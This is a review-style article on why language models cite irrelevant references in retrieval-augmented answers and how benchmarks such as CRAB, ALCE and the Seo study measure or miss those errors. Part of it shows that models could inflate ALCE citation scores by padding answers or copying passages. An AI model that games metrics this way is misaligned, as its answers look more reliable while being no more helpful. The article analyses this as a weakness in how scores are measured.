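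All three examples come from answers the researchers already knew were wrong. In other answers, the models may have expressed similar doubts and then left the reference out. *LIR³AG* (2025), for example, describes a reasoning model that recognised that the retrieved text didn't mention what it needed and used its own knowledge instead. The reasoning text is not a reliable record of what caused a citation either, because the model might have cited the reference whatever it wrote first.

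### Is overthinking to blame?

Zhong and colleagues attribute these errors to overthinking. They say that heavy training on mathematics and code makes the models speculate too much about biomedical questions and confuse specialist concepts.

The labelling results conflict with part of this explanation. If training had damaged DeepSeek-R1's grasp of biomedicine, the model should have labelled references badly, but it wrongly accepted fewer irrelevant references (91) than the related DeepSeek-V3 (112). The problem seems to have arisen while the model was writing its answer.

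Comparisons between reasoning models and related models give mixed evidence that reasoning models cite more irrelevant references. On the English questions, DeepSeek-R1 cited far more of them than DeepSeek-V3, and QwQ cited 169, compared with 110 for Qwen-2.5-32B, the model it was built from. But in French, QwQ's overall score was slightly higher than Qwen-2.5-32B's (70.62 against 69.45). In English, the Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output cited fewer irrelevant references than Llama-3.3-70B (118 against 142). Its overall score was lower because it also cited far fewer relevant ones (131 against 174).

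The strongest counterexample is o3-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI promoted for mathematics, science and coding. It was one of the best models on CRAB, and it cited slightly fewer irrelevant references than it had mislabelled as relevant. Training on mathematics and code therefore can't be enough on its own to cause the error, but without scores for o3-mini's base model, we can't tell whether reasoning made it better or worse.

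*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) gives wider evidence that reasoning models have trouble with misleading text. The study tested seven of them with distracting material added to their prompts. On the MuSiQue questions, Gemini-2.5-Pro's accuracy fell from 87.3 to 85.0 percent with a random document, but to 37.4 percent with a misleading passage written for the question. DeepSeek-R1's fell from 80.0 to 67.2 percent with the misleading passages.

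Lee and colleagues also found that longer reasoning was associated with lower accuracy when distractors were present. Overthinking could explain this, but hard questions could also cause both the longer reasoning and the mistakes. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) found that reasoning versions of models that interpret images generally mentioned irrelevant details more often than the models they were built from, and that these mentions were much more common in wrong answers.

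The training questions may matter more than the training method. Lee and colleagues trained a small Qwen model with rewards for correct final answers, much like the method that Zhong and colleagues blame, but used questions that included distractors. The model's average score with misleading passages rose from 24.6 to 31.5. This suggests that a model trained mainly on mathematics problems, where most of the given information is useful, might learn to find a use for everything in its prompt, though neither group tested this directly.

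### The language of a document

Some influences on citation are unrelated to a document's content. In *Linguistic Nepotism*, Ki, Carpuat and colleagues (2026) measured how a document's language affects citation by changing only the language.

The researchers began with 270 everyday questions, each with English documents that people had judged relevant. OpenAI's o3 wrote a cited answer to each question, and the researchers kept 792 statements whose single citation passed two automatic checks. They gave each statement to six open models, along with the question and the documents, and added an opening bracket. A model was correct if it assigned the highest next-token probability to the right document number. The researchers then repeated the test with the cited document machine-translated into one of eight languages and the others left in English.

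All six models did best when the cited document was in English. The largest, Llama-3.3-70B, scored 85.9 percent with English documents, 77.4 with French and 67.3 with Swahili. Average accuracy across the models was about 8 points lower with Spanish documents than with English, 9 points lower with French and 24 points lower with Swahili.

The models may understand the other languages less well, rather than prefer English as Ki and colleagues suggest. Matching an English sentence to a Swahili document is harder than matching it to an English one. Poor translations could also contribute. The researchers found no clear link between translation quality and accuracy in the main test, but with a second translation system, which translated Arabic badly, Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on Arabic documents dropped to 21.1 percent.

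When the questions were in a language other than English, models tended to favour documents in that language. In 28 of 48 combinations of model and language, accuracy was highest when the cited document was in the language of the question and the other documents were in English. The differences were often small, especially for the larger models.

Ki and colleagues used 231 English questions about Wikipedia to test whether language can outweigh relevance. Each question had one relevant document and one that human annotators had marked as irrelevant. The irrelevant documents came from a search for the question, so they were often on the same topic. The table shows how often three of the models chose the relevant document.

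| Model | Both documents in English | Relevant in Spanish, irrelevant in English | Relevant in English, irrelevant in Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 97.4% | 92.6% | 98.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 94.4% | 86.2% | 97.4% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 83.1% | 71.4% | 87.0% |

Translating the relevant document lowered accuracy in 41 of the 48 combinations, with an average drop of 3.6 points across all 48. Translating the irrelevant document instead raised accuracy in 47. A document's language therefore affects whether a model cites it.

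But Ki and colleagues go too far when they conclude that language influences models' choices more than relevance does. When the relevant document was in Spanish and the irrelevant one in English, Llama-3.3-70B still chose the relevant one more than 90 percent of the time. If language mattered more, the model would usually have chosen the English document. Even in the worst result, Aya23-8B chose the relevant document 56.7 percent of the time when it was in Swahili, which the model doesn't officially support.

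The test also requires a model to cite exactly one document for a sentence that another model has written. It can show that a citation moves to the wrong document, but not that a model would choose to write about an irrelevant document.

### Position, rank and repetition

The order of the documents may also affect citations. In the first experiment by Ki and colleagues, most models were least accurate when the correct document was neither first nor last, and translating it also reduced accuracy most in those positions.

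Part of this effect may come from the number of documents. Only questions with at least three documents have a middle position, and those questions also have more wrong numbers to choose from. Comparing positions among questions with the same number of documents would remove this problem.

In *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026) shuffled ten short documents and found no advantage for those placed early. They measured influence on the answer rather than citations, by removing documents in different combinations and recording how the probability of the original answer changed. The three models they tested, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, relied heavily on a few documents and very little on the rest.

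Those few documents were often not the ones the search step ranked highest. Depending on the models and questions, the top-ranked document was not among the three most influential in 16.0 to 77.5 percent of cases. If influence were unrelated to rank, this would happen in 60 or 70 percent of cases, depending on how the paper counts ranks. On PopQA, a set of questions about single facts, the rate was above 70 percent for Llama and Qwen but near 41 percent for Gemma.

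A model may be right to ignore the top-ranked document. The search models that Randl and colleagues tested also relied heavily on nouns and names shared with the question, so the document they rank first may not contain the answer. *Less is More for RAG* (2026) likewise found only a weak link between search ranking quality and answer quality.

According to *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026), when sources don't conflict, models favour several paraphrases of the same evidence over independent sources. An irrelevant claim repeated across several retrieved pages could therefore influence an answer more than a relevant claim that appears once.

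## Counting errors sentence by sentence, and what each measure misses

Few collections have relevance labels like CRAB's, so researchers often use a claim-level measure instead, checking whether the cited references support each sentence of an answer. This works for any answer whose references are available. But the check doesn't involve the user's question, so an answer full of irrelevant citations can get a perfect score.

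### How ALCE scores a sentence

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the most widely copied claim-level measures. Its benchmark, ALCE, has 3,000 questions in three sets: ambiguous factual questions, questions that ask for a list, and "how" and "why" questions from Reddit. A model answers from 100-word passages and adds numbered citations. Software then splits the answer into sentences, or into items if it is a list.

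Each sentence is given to an entailment model as the hypothesis, with the text of its cited references as the premise. The model outputs 1 if the premise shows the hypothesis to be true and 0 otherwise. Gao and colleagues used TRUE, an 11-billion-parameter model trained on six collections of labelled text pairs.

Let C be the set of references that sentence s cites, and φ(C, s) the entailment model's output when it receives all of them joined together. Citation recall asks whether the references support the sentence between them:

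recall(s) = 1 if C is not empty and φ(C, s) = 1, otherwise 0

Citation precision looks for citations that contribute nothing. A citation c is "irrelevant" if it doesn't support the sentence alone and the remaining citations still support the sentence without it:

φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1

precision(c) = 1 if recall(s) = 1 and c is not irrelevant, otherwise 0

An answer's recall is the average over its sentences, and its precision is the average over its citations. Some later papers, including *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024), combine the two into an F1 score.

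Suppose the medical assistant writes, "Metformin is generally safe in mild kidney disease but not in severe kidney disease," and cites references 1, 2 and 3. Reference 1 is a prescribing guide that rules out the drug in severe disease, reference 2 is a history of the drug, and reference 3 is a study that found it safe in mild disease. References 1 and 3 together support the sentence, so its recall is 1. Reference 2 fails the precision test because it supports nothing in the sentence, and references 1 and 3 are enough without it. Neither reference 1 nor reference 3 supports the whole sentence alone, but both pass because the sentence needs reference 1 for the warning about severe disease and reference 3 for the claim about mild disease. Precision is therefore two out of three, or 67 percent.

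"Irrelevant" in ALCE therefore means that a citation adds nothing to its sentence. The formulas use the sentence and its references, but not the question.

### How often the entailment model is right

Gao and colleagues compared the automatic scores with human judgements of answers from three systems. The entailment model's judgements matched the human ones 85.1 percent of the time for recall and 77.6 percent for precision. The average scores were closer than these rates suggest, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. On the ambiguous questions, ChatGPT's recall was 75.3 when scored automatically and 74.7 when scored by people.

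The model was less reliable at picking out individual bad citations. It found 75.6 percent of the citations that people considered irrelevant, but about a third of those it flagged were fine. ALCE's scores are therefore safer for comparing systems than for deciding which citations to delete from an answer.

Automatic measures are also less reliable once someone optimises for them. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic recall. On the ambiguous questions, this raised automatic recall by 8.6 points but recall as judged by people by only 4.6, so nearly half of the apparent gain came from answers that the entailment model overrated.

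An even easier way to score well is to copy. When the "answer" was the first retrieved passage with a citation to itself, recall and precision were both 99.4 percent. Using only the passage's first two sentences gave 98.7 percent. Gao and colleagues rely on ALCE's other scores to detect copying, and the two-sentence version contained far fewer of the expected answers than ChatGPT's responses (18.9 percent against 40.4).

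But those other scores wouldn't detect irrelevant material added to a correct answer. For the ambiguous questions and the "how" and "why" questions, ALCE's correctness score is the share of expected points that the answer contains, so extra sentences don't lower it. Only the list questions have a score that falls when an answer includes wrong items.

### The dispute over superfluous citations

ALCE doesn't require a model to cite as few references as possible. If three references each support a sentence on their own, all three citations count as correct. Gao and colleagues chose this because human writers often cite redundant sources for credibility, and readers may want several sources for important matters such as medical advice.

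The rules are much harsher when references support only part of a sentence. Suppose the sentence about metformin cites the prescribing guide, the study of mild disease and a second guide that also rules out the drug in severe disease. Neither guide supports the whole sentence alone, and the sentence remains supported if either one is removed. Both guides therefore count as irrelevant, and precision falls to 33 percent, even though each reference supports part of the sentence. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method wrongly penalises partial support. Their human judges could credit it, but the researchers knew of no model that could identify it reliably, and ChatGPT did poorly when they tried it.

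The measure is also harsh because a citation can score only when recall equals 1. If a sentence contains one unsupported detail, every citation attached to it scores zero, including a citation that supports the rest of the sentence.

*On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* argues that ALCE's rules penalize unnecessary and excessive citations too heavily, and proposes more forgiving versions of recall and precision. When GPT-3.5's citations were scored after a second pass had corrected them, switching from ALCE's rules to the new ones raised precision from 39.5 to 72.3 percent, but recall only from 23.7 to 26.1 percent.

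The new rules also change which models rank highest. Among the seven models the paper tested without extra training, Llama 2 7B had the highest precision under ALCE's rules after the second pass (61.6 percent) but the second lowest under the new rules (70.3 percent). Llama 3 8B moved from second lowest (55.4 percent) to highest (76.9 percent).

The paper proposes both the second pass and the new scoring rules, and the second pass looks better under those rules than under ALCE's. It raised Llama 3 8B's precision by 8.9 points under ALCE's rules and by 24.0 under the new ones, and all eleven results in the comparison differ in the same direction. ALCE's rules may miss a real improvement, or the new rules may happen to reward what the second pass does. Human judgements of the same citations would help to show which.

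ALCE's original rules remained in use after this criticism. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) used them to compare citations by Llama-3.1-70B with citations that a specially trained 8-billion-parameter model added to the same answers. The F1 scores were almost identical (59.7 and 59.8), but the small model had higher precision (65.9 against 58.1) and lower recall (54.8 against 61.4).

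Papers that adopt the measures don't always describe them accurately. *CaLM* (Hsu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes recall as requiring at least one supporting citation, but ALCE's formula only requires the citations to support the sentence together. *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations* describes precision as whether each citation supports its sentence. By that description, the two references that each support half of the sentence in the metformin example would both fail. When comparing scores across papers, it is safer to check the code as well as the description.

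### One answer under every measure

The dispute makes no difference to an accept-all answer that gives each irrelevant reference a sentence of its own.

Suppose the question about metformin and kidney disease comes with five references. References 1 and 3 are the prescribing guide and the study. Reference 2 covers the drug's history, reference 4 explains how it lowers blood sugar, and reference 5 lists the available tablet sizes. The model writes five sentences, one for each reference, and each sentence accurately summarizes and cites its reference.

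Every sentence has a citation that supports it, so claim-level recall is 100 percent. Every citation supports its sentence on its own, so claim-level precision is also 100 percent. The more forgiving rules would give the answer full marks too. But only two of the five cited references help answer the question, so reference-level precision is 40 percent.

| Measure | Result for the five-sentence answer |
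|---|---|
| ALCE citation recall | 100% |
| ALCE citation precision | 100% |
| Reference-level recall | 100% |
| Reference-level precision | 40% |
| CRAB's Curation Efficiency | 28.6% |
| CiteControl's main score | 100% |
| Check for the wrong entity | No error |

CiteControl gives full marks only because of the order of the citations. When two documents are necessary, it counts the first three citations, which here include both. If the relevant references had been numbers 4 and 5, the same kind of answer would have scored zero. The entity check finds no error because all five references are about metformin.

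In the earlier one-sentence answer, the model cited a source on the history of metformin for a sentence about kidneys, and its ALCE precision fell to 67 percent. If the model instead cites that source in a separate sentence about the history, precision returns to 100 percent, although the answer is longer and no more helpful. A developer who picks or trains models by this score could therefore encourage them to pad their answers.

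### When a support check catches the error

In CRAB's Salmonella example, the model turned a page about how people catch the infection into a claim about who is "more likely" to get it. A strict support check should reject that claim because the page doesn't compare anyone's risk, but a lenient one might accept it as a paraphrase because most of the words match.

If the model had written "People can catch Salmonella by handling contaminated food," a support check would correctly pass the sentence, even though the citation would be irrelevant to the question of who is most at risk. A support check can therefore catch an entity overlap error only when the model distorts the reference to make it fit. A reference-level measure counts the citation as wrong whether or not the model distorts the reference, but it can't show that the distorted version is worse.

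*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a similar distortion by a research agent running on Claude Sonnet 5. The agent cited a source that attributes the damping of earthquake waves near the Earth's core to temperature, but used its figures to support a claim that the rock's chemical composition causes the damping. The source is real and on topic, and the agent quoted its numbers correctly. A check that looked only for shared keywords would pass this citation, but one that compared the causal claims should reject it.

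Whether ALCE detects a wrong-entity error can depend on whether the sentence names the entity. Suppose the assistant cites a trial of drug Y for the sentence "Drug X reduced heart attacks by 14 percent." The trial never mentions X, so a good entailment model should reject the sentence. But suppose the answer introduces X in one sentence and continues, "In the main trial, the drug reduced heart attacks by 14 percent." ALCE judges that second sentence alone, and "the drug" could be Y, so the trial supports the sentence and ALCE misses the error.

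Caruzzo and colleagues report that wrong-entity answers can pass automated checks. This may be partly because a sentence checked on its own can say "the drug" without identifying which one. Replacing "the drug" with the drug's name before checking each sentence would remove this ambiguity.

A reference-level measure would normally count the trial of Y as irrelevant and penalise any citation to it, even in an honest answer that said no trial of X exists and offered the result for Y as indirect evidence. If the trial covers both drugs and experts labelled it relevant, an answer that swapped the two drugs' results would still get full marks.

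### Verified Misguidance: three scores for deployed systems

In a study of 761,495 citations by ten commercial models with web search, Seo and colleagues assessed more than whether each source supported the claim. They scored every citation from 1 to 5 on three dimensions and counted scores of 1 or 2 as failures. GPT-4o-mini made all the classifications behind the scores.

The first dimension, intent–purpose alignment, had a failure rate of 5.1 percent. GPT-4o-mini sorted each question into one of five types, such as a request for a fact or for instructions, and each page into one of six purposes, such as to inform or to promote. A fixed table gives the score for each combination. For example, for a factual question, a promotional page scores 1 and an informational page scores 5.

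Answer–source fidelity rates how well the cited page supports a claim on a five-level scale, and 30.6 percent of citations fail. In these failures, the page doesn't contain the claim ("fabricated", 24.5 percent of citations) or the claim is taken from a different context ("misattributed", 6.1 percent). An exaggerated claim scores 4 and passes. A claim that contradicts its source scores 3 and also passes, although a reader would surely consider it a failure. Contradictions made up only 1.1 percent of citations, so counting them would raise the failure rate to 31.7 percent.

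Source suitability measures whether a page comes from the right kind of publisher for its subject, and its failure rate is 27.1 percent. The scores come from another fixed table, which pairs ten subjects with six types of publisher. An official medical page scores 5, and a medical blog scores 1.

None of these dimensions measures whether a page helps answer the question. Only alignment depends on the question at all, and only on its type. Suitability depends on the subject of the page, even if that subject is unrelated to the question. If a model answered the metformin question by accurately citing a city's official bus timetable, the citation would pass on all three dimensions.

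The irrelevant reference can even score higher than the relevant one. If the drug's manufacturer published the prescribing guide on its website, the guide would score 2 for suitability and fail, while a history of metformin on a government health site would score 5.

Fidelity comes closest to detecting these errors, but only when a model misuses an irrelevant page. The Salmonella sentence could pass even if GPT-4o-mini detected its distortion, because that might count as an exaggeration. A claim about the wrong entity would count as "misattributed" and fail if the checked text named the entity.

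### How the companies' models differ

Models with few fidelity failures tended to have many suitability failures, and the reverse. The table combines the two models from each company.

| Company | Fidelity failures | Suitability failures | Alignment failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12.9% | 31.3% | 4.3% |
| Perplexity | 28.2% | 30.5% | 5.8% |
| Google | 31.9% | 31.4% | 4.9% |
| xAI | 41.6% | 24.7% | 5.9% |
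| OpenAI | 43.8% | 11.7% | 3.8% |

Suitability scores differ mostly because some models cite official sites where others cite blogs. GPT-5 took 42 percent of its citations from official sources and 5 percent from blogs. Anthropic's two models took about 12 percent from official sources and 32 to 35 percent from blogs. Models from the same company usually had similar scores, so Seo and colleagues infer that the company's search system matters more than the model.

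That inference is weaker for fidelity, because the researchers extracted the text to be checked differently for each company. For OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity, they took the last two sentences before each citation marker, which may include a claim that the citation was never meant to support. For Anthropic, they used the API's "cited_text" field, which normally holds an excerpt from the source page, not the model's own sentence. If they compared that excerpt with the page, a high fidelity score was almost guaranteed. In one of their examples, the "cited sentence" from Claude Haiku 4.5 repeats the page nearly word for word.

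Comparing two models from the same company is fairer, because the extraction method was the same. Perplexity's reasoning model cited fewer pages than its standard model and had a lower fidelity failure rate, 18.0 percent against 34.1 percent. xAI's reasoning model did slightly worse than its other model, by only about 2 percentage points.

Some claims labeled as fabricated also follow from their sources. GPT-5 wrote that about 99.4 percent of people infected with COVID-19 did not die, and cited a page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). On that page, the CDC estimates 146.6 million infections and 921,000 deaths, which gives a survival rate of 99.4 percent. Seo and colleagues present the claim as a fabrication because the percentage doesn't appear on the page.

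The suitability rates depend heavily on the fixed table. Seo and colleagues report failures in 38.3 percent of citations to medical, legal and financial pages, compared with 21.1 percent elsewhere. But the table gives no type of publisher a score below 3 on social and professional topics, shopping and travel, or everyday life, so no citation on these subjects can fail. They make up about a fifth of all citations, and including them automatically lowers the 21.1 percent figure.

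### Pages that nobody could fetch

Seo and colleagues could fetch the pages for only 63.2 percent of the models' 1.27 million citations. They also removed some citations whose text was too short or consisted of code. The published rates cover only the remaining citations. The missing pages were not a random sample, since downloads failed for 68 percent of forum addresses and 55 percent of blog and social media addresses, but only 20 percent of news addresses.

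Seo and colleagues conclude that their failure rates are lower bounds, because forums and blogs are the sources most likely to be unsuitable. This holds for medical, legal and financial subjects. But in the other seven subjects, forums score at least 3, which is a pass, and in programming they score 5. Including a missing Stack Overflow discussion would usually have lowered the failure rate.

Missing PDFs also inflate the suitability failure rate because, according to the paper, the PDF failures were concentrated among research and official sources. About a quarter of the citations that couldn't be fetched pointed to PDFs or office documents. GPT-5 would be affected most, because PDFs made up 17 percent of its citations. Its suitability failure rate of 8.0 percent, already the lowest of the ten models, might be lower if the missing PDFs were included.

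For fidelity, the direction of the bias is unknown. The true failure rate across all 1.27 million citations could be anywhere from 18 percent, if every unscored citation was faithful, to 58 percent, if none was. Neither extreme is likely, but the data don't establish 30.6 percent as a lower bound. The researchers also kept at most 50,000 characters of each page, so a claim from late in a long document could look fabricated.

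### Which measure finds which error

A claim-level measure needs only the answer and the text of the cited references, so researchers can apply it to hundreds of thousands of citations. A reference-level measure is harder to apply to commercial systems because they often don't show the pages they retrieved but didn't cite.

| Measure | Irrelevant reference, described accurately | Irrelevant reference, distorted to fit | Result credited to the wrong entity | Relevant reference left out | Data needed |
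|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE recall and precision | Missed if it has its own sentence | Caught if the judge is strict | Caught if the sentence names the entity | Caught only if a sentence loses its support | Answer and cited text |
| CRAB's scores | Caught | Caught | Caught unless the reference is also relevant | Caught | Answer and a relevance label for every reference |
| CiteControl's main score | Mostly missed | Mostly missed | Mostly missed | Caught if the reference is necessary | Correct answer and a list of necessary documents |
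| Entity check | Missed if the entity matches | Missed if the entity matches | Usually caught | Missed | Question, answer and cited text |
| Fidelity (Seo and colleagues) | Missed | Missed if it counts as an exaggeration | Caught if the checked text names the entity | Missed | Answer and cited page |
| Suitability (Seo and colleagues) | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Cited page and a table of expert-approved scores |
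| Alignment (Seo and colleagues) | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Question, cited page and a table of expert-approved scores |

Relevance labels are the most expensive item in the last column, because experts have to read every reference. A language model could label the references more cheaply, but the labelling test by Zhong and colleagues suggests it would accept many of the irrelevant references that models cite by mistake.

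## What irrelevant citations do to answers, and what reduces them

An irrelevant citation wastes a reader's time, and it can also be a sign that the sentence it follows is false. The most detailed evidence comes from *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, which Kim, Sohn and colleagues revised in December 2026. For the study, eighteen medical experts made 80,482 judgements of the passages retrieved, the passages two models cited, and the answers the models wrote.

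### False statements and irrelevant passages

The study used 200 questions. Half came from patients on an online consultation platform, and half were in the style of the US medical licensing exam. For each question, the search step fetched 16 passages from biomedical papers, textbooks, clinical guidelines and Wikipedia. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B then wrote answers with references.

Kim and colleagues used expert answers to list the facts that an adequate answer must contain, and counted a passage as relevant if it supported at least one of those facts, even partly. By this standard, only 21.8 percent of the retrieved passages were relevant, or about 3.5 of the 16, and nearly a third of the questions had no relevant passage. Of the passages that the models cited, 41.3 percent were relevant for GPT-4o and 43.0 percent for Llama. Both models chose better than chance, but they still cited more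 irrelevant passages than relevant ones.

This standard is stricter than CRAB's. A passage with a useful but optional detail counts as irrelevant, so some of these citations may have been harmless or even helpful. The list of required facts is also open to dispute. GPT-4o chose the facts for the exam questions, and a medical student who did the same for seven questions agreed with it on 80.9 percent of the statements.

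Nine medical residents and clinical fellows then judged whether each statement in the answers was factual. They didn't know which model had written an answer or whether it had used retrieved passages.

| Factual statements | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Citing a relevant passage | 97.1% | 94.0% |
| Citing an irrelevant passage | 95.2% | 85.3% |

When GPT-4o cited a relevant passage, 2.9 percent of its statements were false, compared with 4.8 percent when it cited an irrelevant one. For Llama, the rates were 6.0 and 14.7 percent.

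This association doesn't show that the irrelevant passages caused the errors. A hard question could explain both, because the search is less likely to find anything relevant and the model is more likely to be wrong. Comparing statements within the same answer would partly address this problem, and rerunning the question with different passages would be a better test. The experts also agreed only moderately about which statements were factual (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

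Most of the statements that cited irrelevant passages were true, especially GPT-4o's. A sentence can be accurate but irrelevant, like the one about metformin's launch, so factuality measures only part of the harm. The comparison also gives little information about irrelevant citations that appear alongside relevant ones, because the researchers put any statement with at least one relevant citation in the relevant group.

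The models also omitted required facts. The retrieved passages covered 40.7 percent of these facts, but the passages GPT-4o cited covered only 30.6 percent, and those Llama cited covered only 22.1 percent. Overall, both models' answers were less factual and less complete with retrieval than without it.

Two of the study's examples show that irrelevant passages can affect answers in very different ways. In one, GPT-4o stated that 400 mg was the safest single dose of ibuprofen and cited a study of how the body processes the drug. The cited study used a 400 mg dose but didn't address which dose is safe. Like the Salmonella error, this is an entity overlap error.

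In the other example, someone asked whether poison ivy is contagious. The search step returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama included material from them in its answer. The character shares only a name with the plant, so any sentence that attributed her traits to the plant would be a wrong-entity error. Most readers would notice material about a comic-book character in a medical answer. The ibuprofen claim is much harder to spot, and acting on it could be dangerous.

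### Filtering references before the model writes

The most direct remedy is to filter out irrelevant references before the model sees them, which should reduce both errors. If a model cites every reference it receives, the share of its citations that are relevant equals the share of those references that are relevant. A filter could also help with models like DeepSeek-R1, which cited many references that it had labelled as irrelevant in a separate test. For entity overlap errors, the benefit depends on whether the filter can recognize the irrelevant references that confused the model, and an irrelevant passage about the right drug is the hardest kind to reject.

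Kim and colleagues trained a filter on their experts' relevance labels. They combined it with query rewriting, in which the model writes out its reasoning about the question and that text becomes the search query. They tested the combination on clinical cases published in the JAMA medical journals, with Llama-3.1-8B writing the answers.

Experts checked the citations in 27 of these cases. With the filter and rewriting, 63.7 percent of the cited passages were relevant, up from 49.0 percent with ordinary retrieval, but more than a third were still irrelevant. The model also cited 62.1 percent of the relevant passages available to it, up from 56.7 percent.

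Much of this improvement probably came from better passages rather than better choices by the model. The share of relevant passages among the top eight rose 12 points, from 41.7 to 53.7 percent, close to the 15-point rise for citations. The test changed two things at once, so it can't show how much the filter contributed. It also can't show which error became rarer, because the experts counted all irrelevant citations together.

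The researchers tested the filter separately on 2,374 medical exam questions, but in that test they measured only whether the answers were correct. Llama-3.1-8B scored 56.0 percent with ordinary retrieval, 57.8 with the filter, 58.7 with rewriting and 60.5 with both. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the filter alone raised the score by 0.3 points over ordinary retrieval, while rewriting alone raised it by 1.7.

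Stronger models gained less, and the two strongest did best with no retrieved passages. The table gives results for five of the nine models tested.

| Correct answers on exam questions | No retrieval | Ordinary retrieval | Filter and rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.9% | 56.0% | 60.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.0% | 66.7% | 68.6% |
| GPT-4o | 75.7% | 75.8% | 76.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 78.2% | 76.2% | 77.2% |
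| GPT-5.4 | 82.5% | 79.9% | 81.5% |

GPT-5.4 lost 2.6 points with ordinary retrieval, too much to attribute to chance. With the filter and rewriting it lost 1.0 point, which could be chance, since the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.3 to a gain of 0.3. The loss also shrank on the JAMA cases, from 5.0 points with ordinary retrieval to 1.0 with both remedies. Kim and colleagues suggest that strong models already know most of what these tests cover, so the passages add little but can still mislead. Fensore, Carrillo-Larco and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Does Domain-Specific Retrieval Augmented Generation Help LLMs Answer Consumer Health Questions?*, that four open models answered better without retrieval.

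Turning off retrieval is a poor remedy for bad citations, though. It leaves the reader with no retrieved document to check. It also leaves the model without a patient's records or any guideline that changed after its training, both of which exam questions rarely test.

### The relevant evidence that filters discard

Filters make mistakes too, and a filter that wrongly rejects a relevant reference removes it from the answer. The medical filter's F1 score against the experts' labels was only 0.62. An F1 score doesn't show whether a filter keeps too much or discards too much, but if precision and recall were both 0.62, then from 16 passages with 3.5 relevant ones among them, the filter would keep about 2.2 relevant and 1.3 irrelevant passages. It would remove almost 90 percent of the irrelevant passages, but also more than a third of the relevant ones, which in medicine could include a warning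 against giving the drug.

There was no overall loss of this kind in the 27 clinical cases, where the share of required facts covered by the top eight passages rose from 33.6 to 41.1 percent. However, query rewriting may have found more evidence than the filter lost. Rewriting can also misdirect the search, because it depends on the model's first guess. In one case involving a child, the model first favoured a parvovirus infection, so the search targeted that and found nothing on the correct diagnosis, the tick-borne disease ehrlichiosis.

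In an earlier experiment, Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues looked more closely at what a filter loses (*Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, 2023). They had a model answer each question twice, once with a retrieved passage and once without. An entailment model then checked whether the passage supported the answer produced with it. If it didn't, the system used the answer produced without the passage.

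One of the questions was who plays Jason on the soap opera *General Hospital*. Llama-2-13B answered correctly without retrieval, but incorrectly when given a passage about Jason Gerhardt, an actor known for playing Cooper Barrett. The passage contains the right first name but the wrong role, so a good entailment model should reject it.

The check prevented retrieval from lowering accuracy on any of five question sets, but it also lost some of the gains where retrieval helped. Yoran and colleagues examined cases in which the check had rejected a passage that led to a correct answer. In about half of them, the passage did support the answer and the entailment model was wrong. In at least a third of the others, the passage didn't prove the answer. A model can sometimes still answer correctly by combining an incomplete passage with what it already knows.

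The same difficulty arises when an answer depends on several documents. For the question about a coup in the Congolese capital, a filter that judges each document separately might discard the one that identifies Kinshasa as the capital, because it doesn't mention a coup.

### Measuring how distracting a passage is

A filter sorts passages into relevant and irrelevant, but some irrelevant passages do far more damage than others. *The Distracting Effect*, by Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, offers a way to measure the difference. A model receives a question q and a single irrelevant passage p. Its instructions are to answer from the passage, or to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage doesn't contain the answer. The distracting effect is the probability that the model fails to abstain:

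DE_q(p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

If the model gives "NO-RESPONSE" a probability of 0.3, the passage has a distracting effect of 0.7. Measuring this takes little compute because the model only has to process the prompt, not write an answer. However, the score is also high when a model ignores the instruction and answers from memory. The researchers therefore use the measure to compare passages for the same question, where this should affect every passage's score about equally.

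They then tested whether the score predicts mistakes when the correct passage is also in the prompt. Adding a passage with a distracting effect below 0.2 lowered the accuracy of seven models by 0.5 to 5.4 points, while adding one above 0.8 lowered it by 5.9 to 11.5 points. Even Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell from 81.1 to 75.2 percent.

In one example, the question is which movie features the song "On the Road Again". The relevant passage names *Honeysuckle Rose*. The distracting passage says that many people wrongly believe the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*, yet Falcon-3-3B, a small model, answered with that film. The passage's distracting effect was 1.00 for Falcon-3-3B and 0.04 for Llama-3.3-70B. In general, though, passages that were more distracting for one model tended to be more distracting for the others.

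The higher the search step ranked an irrelevant passage, the more distracting the passage was on average. Adding a second model to reorder the results made the irrelevant passages near the top even more distracting. Amiraz and colleagues explain that whatever causes the search software to rank an irrelevant passage highly can also mislead the language model. Better search may therefore return fewer irrelevant passages but leave the most confusing ones. Zhong and colleagues made a similar prediction when they defended the difficult references in CRAB.

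The results are less clear about entity overlap. The researchers also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write four types of misleading passages. The least distracting type covered a closely related topic without giving an answer, like the sentence about the birth of Abraham Lincoln's son. The most distracting type suggested a wrong answer but described it as uncertain. A matching name seems to mislead models less than a plausible wrong answer does. But the experiment measured whether models answered, so it wouldn't detect a model that answers correctly and then cites a related passage for an extra sentence, as in the metformin example.

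### Training on distracting passages

Developers can train a model to ignore irrelevant passages instead of removing them. Yoran and colleagues tried this with Llama-2-13B and only 1,000 examples for simple factual questions. A third of the examples came with the top search result, a third with a low-ranked result and a third with a random passage from another question. When tested with random passages, the model did about as well as one trained and tested without any passages, which suggests it had learned to ignore the irrelevant ones.

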